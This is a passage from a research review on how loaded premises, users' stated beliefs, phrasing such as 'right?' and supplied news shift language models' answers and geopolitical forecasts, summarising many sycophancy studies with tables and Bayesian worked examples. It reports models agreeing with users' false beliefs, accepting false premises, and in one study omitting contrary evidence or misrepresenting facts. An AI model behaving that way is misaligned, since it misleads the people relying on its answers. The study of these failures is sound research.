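Reasoning raised accuracy in most cases, but it did not consistently make the models less dependent on the premise. Between the neutral and firm versions, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell by 25 points without reasoning and by 15 with it. With reasoning, the drop grew from 8 points to 11 for Qwen 3 32B and from 5 to 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

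Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed some uncertainty in its reasoning. In most of those, it made small errors while assembling supporting evidence and then built on them until it reached a confident wrong answer. In 43% of cases, it left out contrary evidence, presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts.

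The results for claims labelled "mixed" may matter more for forecasting, because the evidence on them doesn't point clearly either way. GPT-OSS 20B gave the correct, neutral reply 25.7% of the time without reasoning and 7.9% with medium reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. The two Qwen models improved slightly, but no model did well. A model that takes sides on an open factual question might also do so on an open premise about a war, though nobody asked these models for probabilities.

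### False premises about politics

Two studies from Bielefeld University tested 2024 models, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, on German politics. Again, the questions were about facts, not forecasts.

Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions that falsely placed a leading politician at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its answers and Llama in 16%. Mistral rejected it in 2% and accepted it in 92%.

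Negating the question did not help the models reject its premise. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84.5% of plain questions, 84.9% of negated ones and 82.8% of those with a word such as "possibly". Llama's rates were 20.5%, 16.3% and 9.4%, so negation and especially words like "possibly" made it less likely to reject the premise. Forecasting questions often include "might" or "could", which may have a similar effect on some models.

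The plausibility of the premise mattered much more for GPT-4o, which accepted 18.1% of false premises about ordinary conference activities, such as giving a speech, but only 1.9% of those about unlikely ones, such as a magic show. Premises about wars are usually plausible, since people tend to ask about offensives they have some reason to expect.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used less absurd falsehoods, which they made by reversing party positions from a German voting-advice tool. For example, they asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats favoured replacing the euro with a national currency, though the party does not favour this. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its answers, rejected it in 38.1%, and was unclear in the rest.

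Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked about each position directly, three times in its true form and three times in its false form. Even when GPT-4o answered all six questions correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three answers to the loaded question only 52.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. On direct questions, it was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no".

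Where GPT-4o got only two or three of the six direct questions right, it seemed to have little idea of the party's position. On 40.6% of the loaded questions in this group, it accepted the false premise all three times. A model forecasting from a premise about next spring is in a similar position, because it cannot know whether the premise is true. The study did not analyse loaded questions with true premises, so a model could have scored well by objecting to every premise.

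### Biasing the question, the premise or both

*FramingQA* tries to separate a loaded premise from a loaded question. In one of its legal examples, somebody wants to sue a chain whose local store has closed. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". Without changing the facts of the case, Kim and colleagues could name the wrong category in the question, draw attention to the person's dissatisfaction with the store, or do both.

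The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about law, finance and medicine. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

| Model | Question names correct option | Question names wrong option | Misleading premise only | Misleading premise and wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 85.2 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
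| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 78.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5 | 41.3 | 74.5 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 77.1 | 51.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7 | 44.0 | 67.4 | 46.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 55.0 | 68.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 76.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 58.9 |

Naming the wrong option caused most of the drop in accuracy. Adding a misleading premise to a question that already named the wrong option lowered accuracy further only for Llama 3.1 70B, and the other eight models did slightly better. Larger models followed the named option less, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the first two columns is 50 points for the smaller Llama model and 6 for the larger one.

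Two problems make it hard to conclude from *FramingQA* that a premise does little harm unless the question is loaded too. First, its premises are mostly real details of the case that favour the wrong answer, so they resemble one-sided evidence more than false claims. Second, the models scored higher with a misleading premise alone (67% to 85%) than on neutral questions (55% to 62%), and a misleading premise should not improve accuracy. In a published yes/no example, the version with only a misleading premise still names the correct category, and similar wording elsewhere could explain the high scores.

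### A premise that is not yet true or false

A model usually can't correct a premise about the future the way it can correct a false claim about the Sphinx, because the premise may still turn out to be true. For example, "Will the coming offensive succeed by 30 June?", asked before any offensive begins, assumes that one will happen. The model can estimate the probability of an offensive and factor it into its forecast, or it can say that the forecast applies only if an offensive happens.

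Suppose the offensive has a probability of 0.4 and would succeed with a probability of 0.5. The probability that A launches an offensive and succeeds is:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

A model that accepts the premise answers 0.5, which is two and a half times as high.

The resolution criteria determine which figure scores better. If the question resolves "no" when there is no offensive, 0.2 is correct, and answering 0.5 adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score, about six times what a swing of 0.12 adds. If the question is void without an offensive, 0.5 is correct. Prediction markets handle conditional questions this way, and Alexander notes that they have to refund bets when the condition doesn't come true.

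More generally, the error from accepting a premise is:

(1 − probability of the premise) × (forecast if it is true − forecast if it is false)

In the offensive example this is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.3, because an offensive that never happens cannot succeed. Accepting a premise therefore does the most harm when the premise is unlikely and the outcome depends heavily on it. If the offensive had a probability of 0.9, accepting the premise would raise the forecast only from 0.45 to 0.50. GPT-4o accepted plausible false premises more readily than implausible ones, which is mildly reassuring, but a premise with a probability of 0.4 can still sound entirely plausible.

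The phrase "the coming offensive" could also be weak evidence that an offensive is coming, because the asker may have seen reports that the model does not have. If that justified raising the probability of an offensive from 0.40 to 0.45, the chance of success would rise to only 0.225, while an answer of 0.5 would require certainty that the offensive will happen.

Checking such a forecast with the apparent opposite, "Will the coming offensive fail?", gives misleading results. A model that accepts the premise answers 0.5 to both questions. The answers add up to 1 and the swing is zero, so the model passes. A model that accounts for the chance of no offensive answers 0.2 to both, and its total of 0.4 looks badly inconsistent. Taking the midpoint makes things worse:

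(0.2 + (1 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.5

Averaging the two correct answers gives the same result as the model that accepted the premise. To convert the second answer, the formula treats "fail" as the only alternative to "succeed", so it counts a future with no offensive as a success.

The opposite question is "Will A not carry out a successful offensive by 30 June?", and its probability is 0.8. Inserting "not" into the original question gives "Will the coming offensive not succeed?", which is ambiguous. It could mean the opposite question (0.8), that an offensive happens and fails (0.2), or the chance that an offensive fails if it happens (0.5).

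None of the experiments above put a premise about a future war into a forecasting question. They suggest that many models would accept such a premise, particularly if it sounds plausible, but they cannot show how often it would lead a model to answer 0.5 instead of 0.2. Asking the model to check the premises first might help.

### Forecasting under a condition

A model that recognises the premise as a condition still has to estimate the chance that the offensive would succeed if it happened. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute found earlier models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Those models seemed not to have fully understood the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to would not say whether current models beat the average smart person at such questions, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead. The institute was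 working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

The institute's published tests of conditional forecasts use simulated worlds, where researchers can replay the future many times. In the June 2026 pilot of *ForecastBench-Sim*, models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, conduct diplomacy and fight. Conditional wording alone apparently did not make forecasting harder for Claude Opus 4.5, whose Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with an empty one. When the condition was a real change in a civilisation's form of government, the score worsened to 0.360.

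The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* tested 24 models more thoroughly. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times, which gave them a good estimate of the true probability of each event. Each model forecast an event, learned one true fact about the later game, and forecast the event again.

Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than 0.05, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Only seven of the 24 models improved. In the example of the offensive, a model like this would raise its probability that the city is captured, but it might answer 0.3 or 0.8 where 0.5 is correct.

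The models updated poorly, but they were also far off before they had any condition to consider. After learning the fact, their mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the original probability exactly and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. The models also did badly on ordinary questions about the same game. The researchers requested the lowest available reasoning setting where they could, so the results may understate what these models can do.

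Models seem to use a condition more easily when its mechanism is explicit. In a disease simulator, *ForecastBench-Sim* specified what share of the population would receive a vaccine (25%, 50% or 90%) and how well the vaccine worked. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. A military offensive is probably more like the strategy game, because its effects depend on how several parties respond.

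The remaining step is to combine the conditional forecast with the probability of the condition. The conditional check of Paleka and colleagues tests this step. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) suggests that joint events make consistency somewhat harder. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast the next day's returns of two stocks, separately and jointly. Adding the joint events made the forecasts less consistent, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point on a measure of how far the stated probabilities are from a consistent set. These were real forecasts, but they were not about geopolitics.

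The arithmetic is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models calculated exact answers when the researchers supplied the starting probabilities and the rules linking evidence to hypotheses. With access to code, they could also approximate answers to problems that have no exact solution. To forecast a war, a model has to estimate both the starting probabilities and the rules itself.

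In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the way of combining probabilities that the offensive example requires, using short invented records instead of forecasts. In one set, an inspection log left unclear which of three faults a machine had. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of an outcome, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the outcome given each fault. The direct answer for the outcome should equal the sum, across the three faults, of each fault's probability times the outcome's probability given that fault.

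For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 0.5, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

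When the direct answer and the sum were far apart, the model's answers were usually inaccurate, but which of the two was better depended on the model. For Gemini, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was more accurate on average, so breaking a question into conditions would not improve every model's forecast.

Potash's direct questions did not assume the machine had any particular fault. A model could do well on this test and still answer 0.5 when someone asks about "the coming offensive".

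## When the asker states a belief

By Bayes' rule, how far an asker's opinion should move a forecast depends on the opinion's likelihood ratio. This is how often people voice the opinion when the event is going to happen, divided by how often they voice it when it isn't. For example, if an analyst predicted a ceasefire in 60% of the cases where one came and 40% of the cases where none did, the analyst's prediction of a ceasefire has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

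The rule multiplies the odds of the event by this ratio. A forecast of 0.20 has odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the forecast after hearing the analyst should be:

0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 0.27

A model that moves to 0.45 instead has raised the odds to 0.82, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for the opinion. If the right forecast is 0.27, this overreaction adds about 0.03 to the expected Brier score, roughly twice as much as a swing of 0.12 does.

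The same opinion should move a forecast near 0.50 by more percentage points than one near 0 or 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.5, for example, raises 0.50 to 0.60 but raises 0.02 only to 0.03. Shifts are therefore easier to compare between studies in log-odds than in percentage points, because the same multiplication always adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the log-odds.

A stated belief should move the forecast only to the extent that it adds new information. If an analyst's opinion rests on news reports already available to the model, it should hardly move the forecast, however good the analyst's record is.

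Nobody knows the ratio in an ordinary conversation, so researchers usually can't determine the right forecast. They have looked for comparisons that don't require knowing it.

### A stranger's belief and the user's belief

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the same probability under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen. In the third, they replaced the name with "I" to make the belief the user's.

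The stranger's belief is included to separate sycophancy from ordinary updating. If the model knows nothing about the user or the stranger, their opinions should be about equally strong evidence. If its forecast shifts more toward the user's belief, the evidence alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The models predicted how unfinished conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether a particular culture would accept them. The first task is a kind of forecasting, and some of the conversations were negotiations, though not between governments. The main results pool all three tasks.

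The table converts the average shifts in log-odds into likelihood ratios, assuming natural logarithms. The last column shows what a forecast of 0.20 would become after the shift caused by the user's belief.

| Model | Stranger's belief compared with none | User's belief compared with stranger's | User's belief compared with none | 0.20 would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
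| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 0.44 |

Every model shifted its forecast significantly further when the user held the belief than when the stranger did. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift also appeared with the stranger, so a test without the stranger would have counted all of it as sycophancy. The two small Llama models shifted only when the user held the belief. The smallest model gave the user's belief almost exactly the same excessive weight as in the example above.

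These figures depend on how the researchers collected the answers. When they averaged five sampled answers per question, the smallest Llama model's total ratio fell from 3.19 to 1.66 and Mistral's fell from 1.90 to 1.19.

The comparison with a stranger could also understate or overstate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only a stranger who expects the outcome may hint that the user agrees. Some of the shift for the stranger would then be sycophancy too. But a user who pastes in a negotiation may be one of the negotiators and know more than a stranger, which would justify a larger shift. The comparison also wouldn't detect a model that overreacted equally to everyone.

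Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's belief made the models less consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely some further evidence was if the outcome happened and if it didn't, then calculated the probability implied by these answers. The calculation left out the user's belief, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. By this standard, the user's belief increased the error of some models and reduced that of others. The error fell where a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence and the user happened to push it in the right direction.

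If a model's ceasefire forecasts are generally too low and it shifts them toward the asker's belief, hopeful askers could improve its Brier score without improving its judgment. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that following a correct belief may be proper updating, which is a reason to test models with both correct and incorrect beliefs. A test of forecasts would likewise need both askers who turn out to be right and askers who turn out to be wrong.

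### Users, experts and reference works

Another way to judge how much weight models give the user is to compare it with the weight they give sources that deserve more. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* did this with two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The researchers took exam questions that each model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

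As in *BASIL*, the models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party. But they followed experts, reference works and the results of lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. If the models agreed with users to win their approval, the user's claim should then have swayed them less, but its effect was about the same. Training on people's ratings could still have caused the agreement, since a habit learned that way might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

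In another version, the prompt stated how often the source had been right, and the models followed the source more often as that figure rose. For a yes/no forecast, such a figure would determine how far the source's answer should move the probability. If a source is right 60% of the time, whichever way the event turns out, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. At 80% the ratio is 4, so a yes from the source should raise a forecast of 0.20 to 0.50. At 90% the ratio is 9, and the same forecast should rise to 0.69. The study used multiple-choice factual questions and did not compare the models' answers with calculations like these.

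A model that resists suggestions from users can also resist them from credible sources. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first answered incorrectly, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98% of cases. Testing only user suggestions would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, because the test would miss how rarely Opus 5 adopts suggestions from credible sources.

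Opus 5 may have moved less because it was more confident in its answers, which would justify the smaller shift. That explanation is less reassuring for forecasts about wars, where a starting forecast of 0.30 is not a firm answer.

The researchers found a similar trade-off in two small open models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Most other abilities were unaffected.

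### "Right?", "maybe?" and a plain preference

How an opinion is phrased can matter as much as whose opinion it is. Tapan Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tested 106 models from more than twenty developers on 20 personal decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as naming a cat, and half had larger consequences, such as choosing a job. None was a forecast or had a correct answer.

Parikh asked about each decision in three ways: whether a named option was the better choice, the same question after listing both options, and whether the user should go with the named option. Parikh compared the neutral version of each wording with one that ended in "right?" and one that ended in "maybe?" For example, "Is Luna the better choice?" became "Luna is the better choice, right?" The models could reply only "yes" or "no", and Parikh tested both options of every decision so that a model's bias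 toward one option would cancel out.

Nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?" in all three wordings, by 21 to 30 percentage points on average. This seems backwards, because if an asker's confidence carries any information, a confident opinion should move the answer at least as far as a tentative one.

This is partly because the two sentences make different claims. A model can reasonably agree that Luna is "maybe" the better name and say the same of Willow. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is harder to read this way, and the gap was smallest for that wording, though still 21 points.

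Adding "right?" often made newer models less likely to agree. In the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the tag than without it, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often with the tag, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. Five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time changed in this direction, and DeepSeek was the exception. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so some of it came from a tendency to answer "yes". The newer models still agreed less often with the tag after this change.

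Newer models' resistance to questions ending in a tag such as "right?" seems to be a response to the tag itself rather than a sign that they have learned to discount what the asker wants. The same models agreed more often when the user stated a preference without a tag. The wording "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the question ended in "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option, though both versions reveal the same preference.

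To find the origin of these habits, Parikh compared versions of four open models from before and after post-training. Before post-training, none agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?" Afterwards all four did, by 10 to 28 points. Post-training also made each model more likely to endorse a stated preference. None learned to resist "right?", so the recent commercial models may have gone through a training step that these four lack.

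If the same pattern holds for forecasts, "They'll sign by June, right?" might lower the probability a recent model gives, while "I'm sure they'll sign by June. How likely is it?" might raise it. The effect of "maybe?" is less likely to appear in forecasts, because a model that gives a number doesn't have to agree or disagree with a hedged claim.

### The neutral question can change the sign of the result

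All of Parikh's figures for "right?" depend on the neutral question used for comparison. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers across the models.

| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Effect of "right?", in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 | −7.1 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 | −1.4 |
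| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 | −17.0 |

Models agree more readily that an option is good enough than that it is the better of two, so their rate of agreement with the neutral question varies from 31% to 71% depending on its wording. When a change of wording raised a model's neutral rate by 10 points, its agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6, so the measured effect of adding "right?" fell by about 4. With "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 81 models and raised it in none. When the question named both options, it lowered agreement in 14 and raised it in 12.

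GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" to 91% of the neutral questions in the first wording, so adding "right?" could raise its agreement by at most 9 points. When the question named both options, its agreement rate on neutral questions fell to 56%, and adding "right?" raised it by 29 points.

Forecasting has the same difficulty. In the earlier ceasefire example, the direct question gave 0.30 and the opposite question implied 0.18. Suppose the model forecasts 0.25 when the asker is optimistic. The forecast has moved away from the asker's view if the baseline is the direct question, but toward it if the baseline is the opposite question. Using the midpoint of 0.24 as the baseline suggests that the optimism made almost no difference.

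One solution is to leave out the neutral question and compare askers with opposite beliefs. If the model forecasts a 0.40 probability of settlement after "I'm sure they will settle" and 0.12 after "I'm sure they won't", the log-odds are −0.41 and −1.99. Half the difference is 0.79, so each stated belief shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.2 on average. This comparison doesn't depend on what counts as neutral, but it can't show whether optimists shift the forecast more than pessimists do.

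*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy by adding matched nudges for and against an answer to prompts that included 500 contested yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. On these questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B answered "yes" more than four times as often, on average, when nudged towards it as when nudged away. These are ratios of answer rates, not likelihood ratios, and a small change in the underlying probability can flip a one-word answer.

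### From question to conviction

Across three sets of questions, Bhalla and Gligorić found that the nudges generally worked better the more certain the asker sounded. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 on the contested questions, where it answered "yes" less than half as often when the asker was certain of "yes" as when the asker was certain of "no".

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) also found that expressed certainty increases sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Other versions attributed the view to "the user", and some denied the claim.

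GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher. Among those other prompts, plain statements drew the least sycophancy and convictions the most. Changing a statement to a belief increased sycophancy more than changing a belief to a conviction did. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

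A forecast given in answer to a question may still be swayed by the asker's belief. Dubois and colleagues tested questions that didn't reveal the asker's opinion, whereas "I'm sure they'll settle. Will they sign by June?" states a conviction and then asks a question. Parikh's "I've settled on Luna" has this mixed form, and it raised agreement in almost every model. The grades covered tone as well as content, so a model could praise the asker's view of the war as thoughtful and still give the same probability.

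A simple statement of belief can have a large effect even when the facts are clear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

### Politically slanted prompts

People who ask about wars often have political loyalties, which they may reveal without stating a belief about the outcome. The developers' own tests of political bias resemble this situation more than questions about cats and couples do, although the tests concern American politics and contain no forecasts.

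OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had a neutral prompt, mildly liberal and conservative ones, and emotionally charged versions of both. GPT-5 graded the replies on five faults, including amplifying the user's slant and covering only one side. The models stayed close to neutral on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially the liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

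Charged prompts change several things at once. One conservative example says that the country is being invaded and asks why the government doesn't use the military at the border. It includes a disputed claim, a policy and strong emotion, so we can't tell from the result which of them affected the answer. A question about when "the butchers" will finally be driven out of a city also combines several premises.

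Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The conditions differed because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions the other models received.

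A sycophantic model could score well on this test, because a model that told every asker what they wanted to hear, with equal skill and detail, would count as perfectly even-handed. The test also measured how often replies acknowledged the opposing view, which is more relevant here. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at only 46% of replies, though many of the prompts had asked it to argue for one side.

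Even-handedness would have to be stricter for forecasts, so that a supporter of A and a supporter of B who ask about the same ceasefire get the same probability unless one of them has provided better evidence. Anthropic says it did not assess international politics, and both companies tested models that are now more than a year old.

### The wording of pressure

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) measured how often small open models abandoned a correct factual answer when a user insisted on a false one. To test how much the result depended on their script, two of the researchers each wrote six alternative ways of applying this pressure before seeing any of the models' replies.

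On average, all three models adopted the false answer less often with the alternative scripts than with the standard one. The rate fell by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a DeepSeek model, and these average differences were statistically significant. For Qwen, individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 points above it. Qwen was tested on only 36 questions, so these extremes amount to eight fewer false answers and three more, and the ranking of individual scripts may be mostly noise.

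A figure such as "the model gives in 80% of the time" therefore depends on both the model and the script. Models also seem to differ in how much the script affects them. *SyPS* (2026), which used social situations, found that some models agreed with the user in almost every version of a prompt, while others were only moderately sycophantic at first but changed a great deal with the wording. A single average score would hide this difference. Appeals for validation and emotional pressure tended to increase agreement.

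Dutta and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27 points more often when the user spread the pressure over several messages than when the user put it all in the last one. The other two models showed no significant difference.

Under Bayes' rule, a model should update on a user's opinion only once, even if the user repeats it. Suppose the model's forecast is 0.20 and the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the user states the opinion four times and the model treats each statement as new evidence, the forecast rises to 0.56 instead of 0.27.

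### When the asker may be an expert

Most of these experiments used false claims or matters of taste, where the user's opinion deserves little or no weight. With geopolitical forecasts, the asker may be a diplomat, a regional specialist or an officer who has unpublished information. Ignoring such people's beliefs would make a model less sycophantic but also reduce its accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues tested a policy that, whenever a model reversed its answer, asked the question again in new conversations without the user's messages. The policy eliminated the few cases in which a false answer had persisted. But in a separate test where the user's corrections were genuine, it reduced the number of correct answers from 163 out of 200 to zero.

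The opposite error, adopting the asker's mistaken belief, may be more common in fields like geopolitics. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models adopted a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. Some of this difference is reasonable, since models have better grounds for confidence in arithmetic. But the expert's answers were wrong in both subjects, and a forecast about a war leaves even more room for doubt than a question of law.

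The paper's theory offers an explanation for sycophancy other than flattery. Users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, so a model can appear more reliable by staying close to what the user already thinks. When the model is less reliable on a subject than its developer advertises, there can also be an incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, away from the user's view. The theory has not been tested on forecasts, which nobody can check until the event is settled.

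A model usually can't verify that someone is an expert, so it should give their claims less weight than a known expert's. In an invented example, users report that the two sides have initialled a ceasefire text. In 1,000 conversations before a ceasefire, 20 real negotiators and 10 impostors say this. In 1,000 conversations with no ceasefire to come, 2 real negotiators and 10 impostors say it. A report from a known negotiator has a likelihood ratio of 20 / 2 = 10 and should raise a forecast from 0.20 to 0.71. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the ratio is 30 / 12 = 2.5, and the forecast should rise only to 0.38.

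So the size of a shift after a claim of expertise isn't enough to show whether a model is being sycophantic or using good judgment. *CheatBench* found shifts towards the asker's belief, but on long-range questions. None of the experiments in this section measured how far a claim of expertise moves a geopolitical forecast, or whether that movement matches the expert's record.

Even a model that gives an expert's opinion the right weight could mislead an expert who treats its forecast as independent of that opinion. Suppose an analyst's opinion should multiply the odds of an outcome by 1.5. If the analyst mentions the opinion to the model, gets the correct forecast of 0.27, and then adjusts that forecast for the same opinion, the analyst counts the opinion twice and ends up at 0.36.

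## How news and other supplied text move forecasts about real conflicts

People often paste news articles into a question about a war, and many automated forecasters search for articles before they answer. An article may report events that the model could not otherwise know about, so it should often move the forecast. But an article can also favour one outcome through its choice of facts and words, and the same sentences can contain both the information and the slant.

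The effect of supplied text is harder to judge than the effect of wording. Any inconsistency between a model's forecasts for a question and its opposite is an error. When someone adds articles, however, some change in the forecast is correct, and a researcher has to work out how much.

Suppose a model gives a 0.05 chance that A will capture a town by June, and then reads that A's troops have reached the suburbs. If such reports appear before 90% of captures and in 30% of cases where the town holds out, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the forecast should rise to 0.14. But newspapers may cover nearly every advance and few stalled attacks. If such reports appear in 60% of cases where the town holds out, the ratio is only 1.5 and the forecast should rise to 0.07. The article is equally accurate either way, so checking its facts would not show which forecast is right.

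### Forecasts about the war in Ukraine

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on a real war. It used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five asked whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy, including negotiations and sanctions. Four models predicted each question's market price between six hours and seven days ahead, at about eight points while the question was open, for a total of about 93,000 predictions. These are geopolitical forecasts, but they predict a price and not the event itself.

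The researchers gave the models five different sets of information. The first contained only a description of the market and its current price. The second added a price chart, and the third added English-language news instead of the chart. The fourth included everything in the first three, plus a map of the front and comments from Polymarket traders. The fifth added Ukrainian military sources to the fourth.

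Three of the models finished training before the outcomes were known. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had training data that extended past the outcomes, so it served as a control. The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction of Russian capture was above the market price seven days later. The last column gives the share of cases in which the English material wrongly raised a forecast.

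| Model | Price only | All English material | With Ukrainian sources | Upward moves that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (later training data) | +0.35 | – | Not run | 72.1% |

For the first three models, the English material raised the average overestimate from 2.0 to 3.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash. On the diplomatic questions, the English material did no measurable harm and slightly improved Flash's accuracy.

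An increase of 1.4 points is small, but every prompt also contained the current market price, which probably kept the forecasts close to it. The same articles without a price might shift forecasts much more. The square of the lean made up only 2% to 9% of the models' mean squared error, and the rest was scatter in both directions.

Khandoga and colleagues mostly attribute the change to English news, but the fourth set contained more than news. The next table compares each model's average error on the territorial questions with the error from repeating the current price. Negative figures mean the model did better.

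| Model | Price only | Price and chart | Price and news | All English material | With Ukrainian sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −4.9% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
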